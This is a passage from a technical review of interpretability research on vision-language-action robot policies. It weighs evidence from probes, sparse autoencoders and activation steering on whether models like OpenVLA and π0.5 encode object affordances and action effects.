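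Kong and colleagues have no mask to test, but they show that their model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the image) concentrates more on handles and openings after training. However, a model can attend to a region without needing it for the action. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes how to check this by covering the target object, the gripper or the background in the camera image and seeing whether the policy still works. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that affordance information isn't directly involved in generating the movement.

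The map used by Xu and colleagues clearly affects behaviour only during an intervention, when it determines which of the policy's proposals the robot carries out. At other times the policy runs without it, so the map shows where the robot ought to go rather than where it will go.

Developers can also train a policy to follow the affordances they give it. In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give π0.5 the position and orientation of a tool's working part, such as the tip of a hook. For 10% of the training data, they change this position or orientation and recompute the movement so that it brings the part smoothly back to its demonstrated path. A policy that ignored the supplied information would get these examples wrong. A test of faithfulness needs the same kind of alteration. Training on such alterations should make the policy more responsive to the affordance, but only a test on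 new ones would show how closely the robot follows it.

### Where people touch and what the robot can do

Even a faithful mask might not represent an affordance for the robot that uses it. *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) takes its training data from first-person videos. Software finds the fingertips and the object in each frame and marks where they overlap, which produces heatmaps of where people touched things. People often hold a mug by its handle, but a robot with two flat fingers might do better at the rim. RAGNet's masks have a similar limitation, because they depend on the image and the task rather than on measurements of the gripper.

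Oh and colleagues reply that affordances should be independent of the body, so that robots can learn from human videos. Besides the heatmap, their model predicts a hand pose and a path for the hand, both relative to the point of contact on the object. A later step turns these into robot actions. This is a sensible way to share data between bodies, but it leaves the hardest part of the question to the later step, which has to determine whether the gripper can handle the mug as a person would.

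Another reply is that training on a robot's own demonstrations adapts the prediction to its body. LIBERO success fell from 95.8% to 67.1% when Yu and colleagues froze their affordance component after its general training instead of letting it keep learning alongside the policy. General knowledge about where to touch things therefore wasn't enough, but the component may have adapted to the simulator's cameras and objects rather than to the gripper.

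Zhou, Wang and colleagues offer the strongest reply by treating a proposed affordance as a hypothesis and testing it. An AI agent reconstructs the scene and an unfamiliar tool in simulation, proposes which part of the tool to use, and tries out the task. In one example, the robot had to lift a ring with a hook. The first region the agent chose missed the ring, another failed to enter it, and a third let the ring slide off because the hook tilted forward. The agent then settled on a flat or slightly hollow part near the tip and kept it almost level during the lift.

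These tests take the robot's body into account, because the simulated arm has to move the new tool's working part along the path the old tool's part followed without colliding with anything or exceeding its reach. Movements planned this way succeeded in 86.1% of simulated attempts. On three real tasks (moving a keyring between pegs, cutting sand and retrieving a plate), the full system raised success by 30.7 percentage points over π0.5. But the agent and the simulator work out the tool's affordances before the robot moves, and π0.5 receives the answer as an input. The result is good evidence that a VLA can use information about what its body and tool make possible, but not that it would compute this information by itself.

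## Do models encode the effects of actions or only the current scene?

A VLA could imitate people well without computing what its actions will do. It might encode that a mug stands 10 cm to the left of the open gripper and compute a motor command directly from that position. Affordances concern what an action would do, for instance that the mug would rise if the gripper closed on it and lifted. Researchers have probed VLAs for both kinds of information, and the evidence is much stronger that they encode the current scene.

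### Objects, relations and the robot's position

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the arm puts a black bowl on a plate. They recorded five successful attempts at each task and labelled a set of statements true or false at every time step. Some statements described objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and others described the action, such as "the gripper is holding the bowl" or "the arm should move towards the plate". Linear probes on most of the model's layers classified these statements with over 90% accuracy in attempts not used to train the probes.

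High accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training steps, but they didn't balance the rest. For a statement that was true 3% of the time, a probe that always answered "false" would be right 97% of the time. Probes on the initial embeddings did significantly worse than those on later layers, so the later ones probably do more than guess the more common answer.

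The tasks also made probing easy, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Only the two bowls start in different places from task to task, and the destination is always the plate. The arm should move to the bowl before the grasp and to the plate afterwards, so where it should move mostly follows from whether it is holding the bowl. Decoding where the arm should move is therefore weak evidence that OpenVLA encodes a plan.

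Buurmeijer and colleagues probed four VLAs for continuous quantities. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 if a probe's predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average. The gripper's position was easy to decode, with scores from 0.81 to 1.00, and scores for its orientation ranged from 0.53 to 0.99. Scores for the movements the robot was about to make were well below these in every model and dataset. They were also about a third lower in recordings from real DROID robots than in LIBERO, while the scores for position and orientation hardly changed.

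Several of these models receive the robot's joint state as input, so some of the position scores may just reflect that input. OpenVLA receives only a single image and the instruction, so it must have extracted the gripper's position from the image.

The scores on movements may be lower partly because Buurmeijer and colleagues probed the backbone but not the action expert, where flow matching determines part of the movement. They also suggest that people who operate real robots move in more varied ways, so the same scene can lead to different movements. But even a perfect probe for the next movement would show only that the network encodes what the robot is about to do, not what will result.

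### Parts and uses in vision models

A VLA's pretrained vision networks may already contain some of what affordances require. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides the problem into two abilities, finding an object's parts and linking an action to the right part.

To study object parts, researchers froze several vision models and trained a single linear layer on each to mark the regions of an image that afford seven kinds of use. Models that had scored higher on earlier tests of three-dimensional geometry also marked these regions more accurately. Adding estimates of depth and surface orientation helped SigLIP, one of OpenVLA's two image encoders, but barely helped the other, DINOv2, which suggests that DINOv2 already encodes much of this geometry.

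They then took the features of one patch on a mug's handle and looked for similar patches elsewhere. In a scene with only ring shapes, the newer DINOv3 responded to every ring, whatever its colour or material. When the scene showed whole objects, it responded much more weakly to rings that weren't part of a cup. A gripper could hold a loose ring as easily as a handle of the same shape, so these features seem to mix what a part is like with what object it belongs to.

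To study actions, Zhang and colleagues asked an editing version of Flux, an image-generation model, to add a hand performing an action, such as holding a knife. They recorded which parts of the image the model associated with the verb. For verbs such as "cut" and "drink", these were the parts where contact would occur, sometimes even when the model failed to draw the hand.

Combining these maps with DINOv3's parts brought them closer to reference maps of where people interact with objects. The error fell from 1.83 to 1.49. Two weakly supervised methods trained for this task had errors of 1.79 and 1.41.

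The maps change with the verb, so they depend on the action as well as the object. But they show where a human hand would probably go and don't predict whether a grasp would hold. The two kinds of information also came from separate models, neither of which controls a robot.

### Predicting how the scene will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, probed OpenVLA for future states. They averaged the model's embeddings of all the image patches at time *t* into a single vector, *e*ₜ. They then trained probes to predict the change *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ over the next *k* steps from the model's activations at time *t*. Predicting *e*ₜ₊ₖ itself would have been too easy, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

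The best probes achieved an *R*² of only 0.09 to 0.18 over one step, depending on the LIBERO suite, but 0.52 to 0.67 over 30 steps. In all four suites and at every horizon, they beat probes that received only the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

This conclusion is too strong, because the probe never receives a candidate action. It predicts how the scene will change if the task takes its usual course. Attempts at the same LIBERO task look similar, so a probe could predict the scene 30 steps ahead from the task and how far along it is, even if the activations don't encode what any action does.

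Fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO narrowed the advantage over the embeddings. That result seems to count against this explanation, because fine-tuning must have made the model more familiar with these tasks. But the probes were trained on LIBERO, so they could have learned the usual course of each task even from a model that hadn't learned it.

The comparison with embeddings has a weakness too. The baseline averages the embeddings over patches before the network has processed the image, which blurs where each object is. Later layers can combine information from different patches before their activations are averaged, so the activations may have done better just because they preserve the current layout better.

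### An action-conditioned probe

To find out if a network encodes what an action would do, researchers need to vary the action while keeping the scene fixed. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a probe for this. In their action-conditioned probe, the weights aren't fixed but depend on a candidate action chunk, **u**:

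predicted quantity = *w*₁(**u**) *z*₁ + *w*₂(**u**) *z*₂ + …

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on come from the activations. The predicted quantity could be the mug's height after the robot has carried out the chunk.

To turn a chunk into weights for the probe, Jeong and colleagues use the path signature, a list of numbers that summarises how several commands vary over time. The first level contains the total of each command over the chunk. The second contains a number for each ordered pair of commands, which measures how much of one came before the other. Higher levels do the same for longer sequences of commands.

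Their example is a vehicle on a flat surface. It has a sideways position *y* and a heading θ, and its commands are a forward speed *v* and a turning rate ω. For small angles, *y* changes at the rate θ*v*, and θ changes at the rate ω. The sideways position at the end is then exactly

*y*_end = *y* + θ*S*₁ + *S*₂₁

Here *S*₁ is the total distance driven. *S*₂₁ is the integral of ω(*t*₁)*v*(*t*₂) over all pairs of times with *t*₁ before *t*₂, so it is large if the vehicle turns before it drives.

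Suppose the vehicle starts at *y* = 0.1 m with a heading of 0.2 radians. In one plan, it turns at 1 radian per second for half a second, then drives at 1 m per second for half a second. In the other, it makes the same two moves in the opposite order.

| Plan | Distance driven, *S*₁ | Turning before driving, *S*₂₁ | Final sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, then drive | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.45 m |
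| Drive, then turn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.20 m |

Both plans contain the same amount of turning and driving, and only *S*₂₁ depends on the order. The formula has the form of an action-conditioned probe, where the numbers *y*, θ and 1 come from the state and the weights 1, *S*₁ and *S*₂₁ come from the action.

Jeong and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result. For any finite set of physical quantities and any desired accuracy, there is a list of numbers describing the state from which probes of this form can predict all the quantities after any permitted action. The theorem requires limited commands, a short enough time span and very smooth dynamics. A gripper touching a mug probably violates the smoothness condition, since contact forces begin abruptly. They also prove only that a suitable representation exists, and a trained VLA may not have it.

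The vehicle example also shows how easy it is to misread a successful probe. The state part contains only the vehicle's current position and heading, while everything about the effects of turning and driving is in the probe's weights. An action-conditioned probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the network encodes nothing beyond the current scene.

### Two mugs and 32 candidate chunks

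Jeong and colleagues tried the probe on OpenVLA-OFT with one LIBERO task, in which the arm puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. For each of 404 moments taken from 50 attempts, they restored the simulator to the same state 32 times and ran a different chunk of eight actions each time. Each chunk lasted about 0.4 seconds. One was the policy's own, and the other 31 were smooth variations on it.

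The probes used activations from the last layer, which a small network called the action head converts directly into the chunk. These are the *R*² scores for how far each mug moved, on attempts that the probes had never encountered:

| Movement of the mug | Probe ignores the chunk | Chunk has the same effect in every state | Action-conditioned probe | Neural network given the activations and chunk |
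|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, first horizontal direction | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White, second horizontal direction | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yellow-and-white, first horizontal direction | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Yellow-and-white, second horizontal direction | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

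The action-conditioned probe does almost as well as a more flexible neural network. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects, in a way that depends on the state.

A simpler explanation is that the activations encode whether the gripper is holding the mug, and the probe combines this with the action to predict how far the mug will rise. Let *g* be 1 if the gripper is holding the mug and 0 if it isn't, and let *S* be the distance by which a candidate chunk raises the gripper. The mug then rises by roughly *g* × *S*. For example, a chunk that raises the gripper by 3 cm raises a held mug by 3 cm and leaves any other mug where it is. The probe receives *S* as part of the action, so the activations only have to supply *g*, which is a fact about the current scene. A probe that added an effect of the state to an effect of the chunk couldn't compute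 this product, so this explanation predicts its lower score.

A probe given no information about the chunk already reaches 0.66 to 0.91, as the first column of the table shows. This is possible because the last layer determines the policy's own chunk, and all the candidates are variations on that chunk. The activations encode what the robot is about to do, which largely determines how the mug will move.

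Jeong and colleagues stress that a probe for the mugs' current heights predicts their heights after the chunk poorly, with scores of 0.64 and 0.62, and that adding the action-conditioned part raises these to 0.95 and 0.96. But adding the same baseline as before instead, a prediction of the change that ignores the chunk, already raises both scores to 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore comes from information about the robot's own next movement.

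Giving the probe the candidate chunk still helps. For the white mug's height, it cuts the unexplained variance from about 17% to 8%. But to show that the network contributes more than the current scene, the probe would have to beat one given the mugs' true positions, whether the gripper was holding them, and the same chunk. If the two probes scored similarly, there would be no reason to think that OpenVLA-OFT had computed the candidates' effects. Jeong and colleagues don't report this comparison, or one with an untrained network or the features of an ordinary vision model.

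The average scores may also hide errors in the cases that matter most for affordances. It is easy to predict that a mug will stay still when the gripper isn't touching it and move with the gripper when carried. Prediction is harder just before contact, when the fingers might close securely on the mug or knock it over. These moments are probably a small part of the data, so a probe could get them wrong and still score above 0.9.

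### Steering with the probe

Jeong and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised policy that picks chunks at random, stronger steering never reduces the average physical outcome. Steering with strength α multiplies each chunk's probability by *e*^(α*q*), where *q* is the chunk's physical outcome. As α increases, the average outcome rises at a rate equal to the variance of the outcomes. For example, suppose the vehicle is equally likely to finish 0.25 m to the left or right. With α = 4, steering multiplies the probability of finishing on the left by 2.72 and on the right by 0.37. After rescaling, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average outcome has moved from 0 to 0.19 m to the left.

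OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same chunk from the same activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Jeong and colleagues instead used the probe to find which changes to the chunk would have a given effect, such as raising a mug, and then used the action head to find which changes to the activations would produce the changed chunk. They made those changes in the last layer and ran the resulting chunk in the simulator.

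The edits worked as intended in 138 of 140 test states. Across the range of strengths the researchers tried, the edits shifted the outcome by a median of about 9 to 13 mm, depending on the quantity. The directions were almost identical to those the researchers found by testing small edits in the simulator.

Edits that used the probe without the action head were much weaker. Edits based on an ordinary probe for the current state often had the opposite of the intended effect. When the researchers changed the activations so that the white mug appeared closer to its plate, the arm left it further from the plate in all 20 states tested. They suggest that the policy might be compensating for the perceived state, but haven't tested this.

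In a longer run, they repeated the edit before each of six chunks. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug when they steered towards it, 11.8 cm without steering, and 20 cm when they steered against it. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper about 3 cm closer to that mug, but the arm still headed for the white one.

This is good evidence that the probe accurately predicts the effects of small changes to a chunk, but weak evidence that the policy itself makes such predictions. The edit is immediately before the action head, so it comes close to rewriting the motor commands, as did the injections into the last layers of π0.5. For the mugs' heights and distances from the plates, the researchers also chose states in which at least half the candidate chunks moved the mug by more than 2 mm. In most of these states, the gripper was probably already touching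 or holding the mug.

### Policies that predict future images

If ordinary VLAs encode little about the effects of their actions, policies that learn to predict the future might encode more. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compares three VLAs with four such policies, which it calls world action models. The researchers trained SAEs on each model's activations and used a classifier to sort the features into three types. Memorised features are specific to certain episodes or objects, reactive features follow the current situation, and predictive features carry information about later states or actions.

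| Policy | When it predicts the future | Predictive features in the current-image activations | Predictive features in the future activations | Median time to compute a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Before choosing an action | 17.0% | 53.2% | 4.7 s |
| VLA-JEPA | Only in training | 13.2% | 16.9% | 1.6 s |
| FastWAM | Only in training | 4.0% | 7.3% | 1.4 s |
| Cosmos Policy | Together with the action | 2.7% | 5.9% | 1.0 s |
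| π0.5 | Never | 1.2% | none | 0.1 s |
| π0 | Never | 0.8% | none | 0.2 s |
| X-VLA | Never | 0.3% | none | 0.3 s |

The 53.2% figure is unsurprising because LingBot-VA represents its predicted future in those activations. Comparing the current-image activations is fairer, and the VLAs have the fewest predictive features there too. Mai and colleagues call their labels weak and their evidence associative. The policies also differ in many ways besides whether they predict the future.

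These low percentages can be consistent with the high scores of Jeong and colleagues, because a probe can compute a prediction from many features that each describe only the present. Both results would make sense if VLAs encoded the current scene and the robot's next movement, with few separate features for what will happen afterward.

Learning to predict the future may make a policy's behaviour more precise. Cosmos Policy and π0.5 had similar success rates on LIBERO (98.0% and 96.6%), but Cosmos Policy moved the objects it should have left alone only about a twentieth as far as π0.5 did. FastWAM also learns to predict the future but moved them as far as π0.5 did, so this training doesn't guarantee more precise behaviour.

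In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They added prediction to one policy in four ways, each time training it to predict the features that a separate vision model would compute from upcoming camera frames. The success rate rose from 96.7% to between 97.6% and 98.6% on LIBERO, and from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2% on the harder LIBERO-Plus.

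The breakdown by type of change suggests that the policies didn't learn much more about the effects of their actions. When the camera moved, prediction improved success by 6 to 12 percentage points. When the robot was set up differently, three of the four versions did worse than the original policy, and the fourth gained only two points. Learning more about what the arm's movements do should have helped with the different robot setups. The gains seem to come more from better tolerance of unfamiliar images.

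None of the four versions uses a candidate action to predict the future. They predict from the images and the instruction, so their predictions describe how a task like those in the demonstrations normally continues. To compare the rim and handle grasps, a model would have to predict a separate future for each. Mai and colleagues mention planners that do this, such as LeWorldModel, but didn't include any in their comparison.

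### How the evidence fares on the five tests

The first of the five tests under the representational view is whether a probe can decode whether an action would succeed. These studies decode positions, simple relations and short movements of objects, but none of the VLA probes predicts whether a grasp that hasn't begun would hold. Molinari and colleagues come closest to making the required comparison with a probe trained on the model's inputs, but their embedding baseline is weak.

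No VLA experiment here tests whether the information goes beyond object identity. DINOv3 responded more weakly to rings that weren't part of a cup, which is a reason to doubt that the information does.

Jeong and colleagues partly meet the requirement that predictions depend on the candidate action. Their predictions vary with the action chunk, but all the chunks are variations on what the policy was already going to do, and the probe, rather than the policy, may be working out the effects of each action. A better test would use complete approaches to the mug's rim, sides and handle, starting before the gripper touches it.

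Nobody in these studies swapped the gripper to test whether the predictions changed with the robot's body. The steering experiment shows that edits to the last layer move the arm in predictable ways, but it doesn't show that the policy uses predictions to select its actions.

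## Does the policy use what can be decoded?

Researchers test whether a VLA uses what it encodes by editing its activations and watching what the robot does, or by changing the instruction and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. Editing activations has changed which part of a coffee mug a real robot arm grasps. But VLAs often ignore which object an instruction names, even though a probe can decode the name almost perfectly.

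### Slower and lower

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two VLAs without training any probe. Each layer of the backbone has a feed-forward part, which adds up thousands of fixed lists of numbers called value vectors:

output = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + …

The value vectors **v** are the same for every input, while the weights *a* depend on it. Each value vector has the same form as the network's final output, so researchers can work out which words it makes most likely. One vector in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces action tokens, has "slow", "slowest" and "calm" among its top words. Häon and colleagues choose a group of vectors by their top words and hold those vectors' weights at a fixed value while the robot runs.

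Such word patterns were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0 no longer outputs words. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer, so there was no clear point where the network switched from processing words to processing movements.

In simulation, raising the weights of "fast" vectors in OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% further on average than raising those of "slow" vectors. The effect sizes ranged from slightly negative to large across configurations. "Up" vectors from the second half of the network had far more effect than those from the first.

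For a test on a UR5 arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations in which operators put a toy penguin in a basket, lifting it to a low, medium or high position under the same instruction. Raising six "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts in ten attempts, but raising "high" vectors produced lifts much like those without steering. In a second task, "slow" vectors reduced the speed of the commands, while "fast" vectors had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movements were already high and fast. Six randomly chosen vectors also made little difference, which counts against the idea that any disturbance lowers the arm, though the researchers tried only one random set.

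The evidence from the real arm is stronger for height than for speed. The arm carried out the steered commands in the height test, but in the speed test it carried out only the unsteered commands while the researchers computed the steered ones alongside. Nobody therefore measured whether steering would have made the arm complete the task more slowly.

These experiments show that activations associated with words such as "low" can affect movement. But height and speed are properties of the movement itself, and a robot can lift a mug to a lower height without information about how it could grasp the mug.

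### Steering a grasp

Buurmeijer and colleagues steer a probe's output into a range instead of to a single target. The change is still **u** = (*t* − *r*)**w** / ‖**w**‖², where *r* is the probe's output and **w** its weights, but *t* is now the nearer end of the range. If *r* is inside the range, the controller adds nothing. The probe's input is the average over all tokens, and the controller adds the same **u** to every token. The researchers prove that this is the smallest change to the tokens that moves the average by the required amount.

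Suppose a layer has two tokens with activations (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, 0.4), so the average is (0.1, 0.2). With weights (2, 1) and no constant, the probe's output is 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the range is 0.8 to 1, the controller adds 0.4 × (2, 1) / 5 = (0.16, 0.08) to both tokens. The average becomes (0.26, 0.28), which raises the output to 0.8, the bottom of the range. If the output had started at 0.9, the controller would not have changed the tokens, whereas a fixed push of the same size would have raised the output to 1.3.

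Buurmeijer and colleagues first used the controller to make π0.5 lift objects in LIBERO either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. The robot met each limit much more often than without steering and still completed most tasks. The value-vector method kept the lift under 10 cm in about 74% of attempts but never reached 20 cm, which fits the earlier finding that "low" worked and "high" didn't.

Drawing up to 100 candidate action chunks and choosing the one that best respected the limit succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. The controller must therefore have done more than select movements that the random noise in flow matching would often have produced anyway. Clipping the motor commands also worked well, so an engineer who only wants to limit height doesn't need to change the activations.

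Clipping is much less useful for deciding which part of an object to grasp, or which object to take. The table gives the share of attempts in which π0.5 made the choice that the researchers preferred:

| Preferred choice | No steering | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug by the handle, real arm | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Wine bottle by the base, simulation | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
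| Banana instead of a metal fork for a blender, real arm | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl instead of a plastic one for an oven, real arm | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts with the real arm, and the controller led it to the designated safe object all 50 times in each task. A true failure rate of about 6% could still produce that result. The researchers counted an attempt as successful once the arm had handled the object, and didn't test whether it could finish loading the blender or the oven.

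### A choice of grasp or a different approach?

Of the results in this literature, the mug result comes closest to steering a choice between affordances. The mug contained coffee, so a rim grasp put one finger of the gripper in the liquid. The mug afforded both grasps, and the arm picked it up in every attempt, with or without steering. The edit therefore changed which grasp the robot used without causing any failed pickups. If the edit had just pushed the arm crudely, the arm would probably have missed sometimes.

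But the probe learned to predict which grasp the robot would make, rather than which grasps the mug afforded. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted it to the 50 unsteered attempts, only seven of which ended at the handle, and labelled each attempt by the grasp the robot made. The probe therefore had no examples of what would have happened if the robot had tried the other grasp.

Any difference between those seven attempts and the other 43 could have helped the probe. For example, the arm may have come in lower or turned its wrist earlier. Steering along the probe's weights might then have shifted the approach so that the gripper arrived near the handle, and the policy's ordinary visual corrections could have completed the task. The affordance map described under the engineering view worked similarly, by moving the gripper close to a displaced object and letting π0 finish. A similar explanation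 could apply to the wine bottle, because its base and top are at different heights.

Turning the mug would help distinguish the explanations. The researchers could fit the probe with the handle on the right, then put the handle on the left and apply the same edit. The arm should go left if the edit amounts to "take the handle", but still go right, and probably end up at the rim, if it amounts to "approach from the right". Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report this test.

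The object choices have a similar gap. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers arranged the objects, and if the banana always lay on the same side of the table, an edit that favoured that side would select it every time. If they swapped the banana and the fork between attempts, the perfect scores would be strong evidence that the edit selected an object rather than a side. Even then, the robot could grasp both objects, so it would have been choosing between objects rather than between things it could and couldn't do.

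### Redirecting a reach through the word, the image and the place

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that a VLA uses information about objects at several stages. An ordinary SAE feature is a single number, but a quantity like the gripper's position needs three, so the researchers trained featurizers whose features are small blocks of numbers that activate together. They used about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes and kept every token separate.

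They placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2, an open VLA, to pick up one of them. They then looked for a small set of features that would redirect the first action chunk towards the other object, without any change to the image or the instruction. Having found such a set in some scenes, they tested it in 52 comparisons from new ones. The scores show how much of the effect of replacing all the activations at that point the edit reproduced:

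| Where the edit took place | Average number of three-number blocks | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, at the noun in the instruction | 2.2 | 84% |
| Layer 7, at 63 image tokens | 20.4 | 85% |
| Layer 23, at the token that gives the action | 1.0 | 99.7% |

Ordinary SAEs did about as well (82%, 97% and 98%), though they usually needed more features. So the result doesn't depend much on the new type of feature.

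The first two rows matter most. An edit in layer 23 comes close to rewriting the motor command, as do the edits by Jeong and colleagues to the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT. After an edit to the noun in layer 3, the network still has to find the other object in the image and work out how to reach it. The arm's predicted movement changed in new scenes, which suggests that the features at the noun normally help select the target. But these scores cover only the first predicted chunk, and the researchers redirected the reach to another object without changing how the robot would grasp it.

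SAE features of π0.5 also steered which object a real DROID arm chose when its instruction was empty, according to Grant and colleagues' description of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026). With no competing instruction, even a weak preference might have decided the choice.

The featurizer study adds a different kind of evidence, from training. It found a feature associated with recovering from failure and traced it to fewer than 1.4% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data. When those tokens were masked during training, the robot no longer showed the behaviour. This links the feature to the examples that taught the behaviour, but the network might carry out the recovery through other features that the same examples produced.

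### Features that make no difference

Many features have clear labels but no measurable effect on behaviour. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues found a feature that perfectly separated the long LIBERO tasks that involve opening something from those that don't, and similar features for putting and interacting. In a separate test on LIBERO-Object, they removed features selected for their association with concepts, and the success rate stayed at 93%. Removing features selected for their correlation with the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

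Across all concepts and tasks, removing one feature made no difference in 54% of cases for π0.5, 92% for OpenVLA-OFT and 28% for SmolVLA. The policy may still use the concept in these cases. If three features all carry the information that a drawer is open, the policy can get it from the other two after researchers remove one. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence that the policy uses a concept than a failed removal is that it doesn't.

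Another experiment by Grant and colleagues shows how hard such results can be to interpret. They identified the 20 of the 1,024 activations in the last layer of π0.5's action expert that best distinguished four goals, and replaced them with values recorded during a different task. Success stayed at 100% for three pairs of tasks and was 67% for a fourth, whereas replacing all 1,024 reduced success to zero for four of the five pairs. The 20 activations contained information about the goal that had little influence at that point, which is unsurprising because the choice of goal should already have shaped the movement by the last layer. But replacing 15 activations that affect the direction of movement had just as little effect on success, so the edit may have been too small to matter.

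Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, look for features that matter by starting from what the robot does. Their software marks the moments needed to reconstruct the gripper's path from straight lines, which often include a turn towards an object or the start of a lift. It groups similar moments and ranks SAE features by how sharply their activity rises, falls or spikes there. To test a feature, the researchers multiply its activity by a factor α and add only the resulting difference to the network's activations:

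new activations = old activations + (α − 1) × feature's activity × feature's direction

Setting α to 0 turns the feature off, and setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged. In OpenVLA, turning off single features that ranked highly by this method measurably lowered success. In π0.5, editing single features in the backbone had little effect, but performance collapsed after edits to action expert features chosen by almost any of the rankings.

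The collapse is poor evidence about what those features mean, because if turning off nearly any very active feature ruins the movement, the expert is sensitive to disturbance in general. Jin and colleagues also found that editing single features changed a real robot's motion in ways that success rates didn't reflect, but they acknowledge that their edits couldn't cleanly isolate the responsible variables.

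### Why averaging ruined the reconstructions but not the steering

Two results on π0.5 seem to conflict. When Grant and colleagues averaged the action expert's activations over the 50 positions of the action chunk and rebuilt them with an SAE, task success fell to 3.3%. Buurmeijer and colleagues also averaged activations, but their controller changed grasps without making the arm fail.

The main reason is probably that the groups put different values back into the network. Suppose two positions in a layer have activations of 3 and −1, which average 1. Grant and colleagues' method in effect writes 1 into both positions, which erases the difference of 4 between them. In the action expert, the later layers use such differences to identify which part of the movement each position represents. A controller that uses the average only to compute a shift, say 0.5, and adds it to both positions gets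 3.5 and −0.5, which still differ by 4.

Averaging can still remove information. Activations of 3 and −1 at two positions have the same average as −1 and 3, so a probe on the average can't recover which position had the higher value. This would matter for finding where a handle is in the image, but it may not matter for predicting the upcoming grasp if that information is spread over many tokens.

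The two groups also edited different parts of the model. Buurmeijer and colleagues worked in the backbone, where the tokens stand for pieces of the image and the instruction. But the location can't be the whole explanation. When Grant and colleagues put averaged reconstructions into the backbone, the robot never succeeded with edits in layers 0 to 12, and success rates reached 60% to 85% only in layers 14 to 17. Buurmeijer and colleagues demonstrate their controller in layer 9, where those reconstructions failed.

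Results from a different write-back method support this explanation. When Grant and colleagues added the SAE's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2% to 82% in GR00T N1.5. They didn't try this on π0.5, where the conflict arose.

Keeping the tokens separate doesn't always solve the problem. Jin and colleagues trained an SAE on individual tokens in layer 16 of OpenVLA. It explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot failed every task when they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions. OpenVLA chooses each of seven action tokens from 256 possible values, so a tiny error can change which value it chooses. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The image then stopped changing, so the policy received no new input that could get the arm moving again. With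 the same procedure, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every layer they tested.

### Instructions that the network encodes but doesn't follow

Researchers can conveniently test whether a policy uses decodable information by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Grant and colleagues gave five VLAs six types of prompt, including the correct instruction, an empty one, and one that told the robot not to do the task. Linear probes on late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction.

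This doesn't mean that π0.5 ignores language. Demonstrations pair instructions with people carrying them out, so the policy has probably had no reason to learn what "don't" requires. And removing the instruction altogether had a large effect on some models and tasks:

| Model | LIBERO-Object, correct | LIBERO-Object, empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct | LIBERO-Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
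| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a layout, so the scene doesn't indicate which task to do, whereas each scene in LIBERO-Object goes with one target object. Every model that Grant and colleagues tested on both suites depended more on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal. Yet on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA are at opposite extremes in how much they depend on the instruction, so the scene can't be the only influence.

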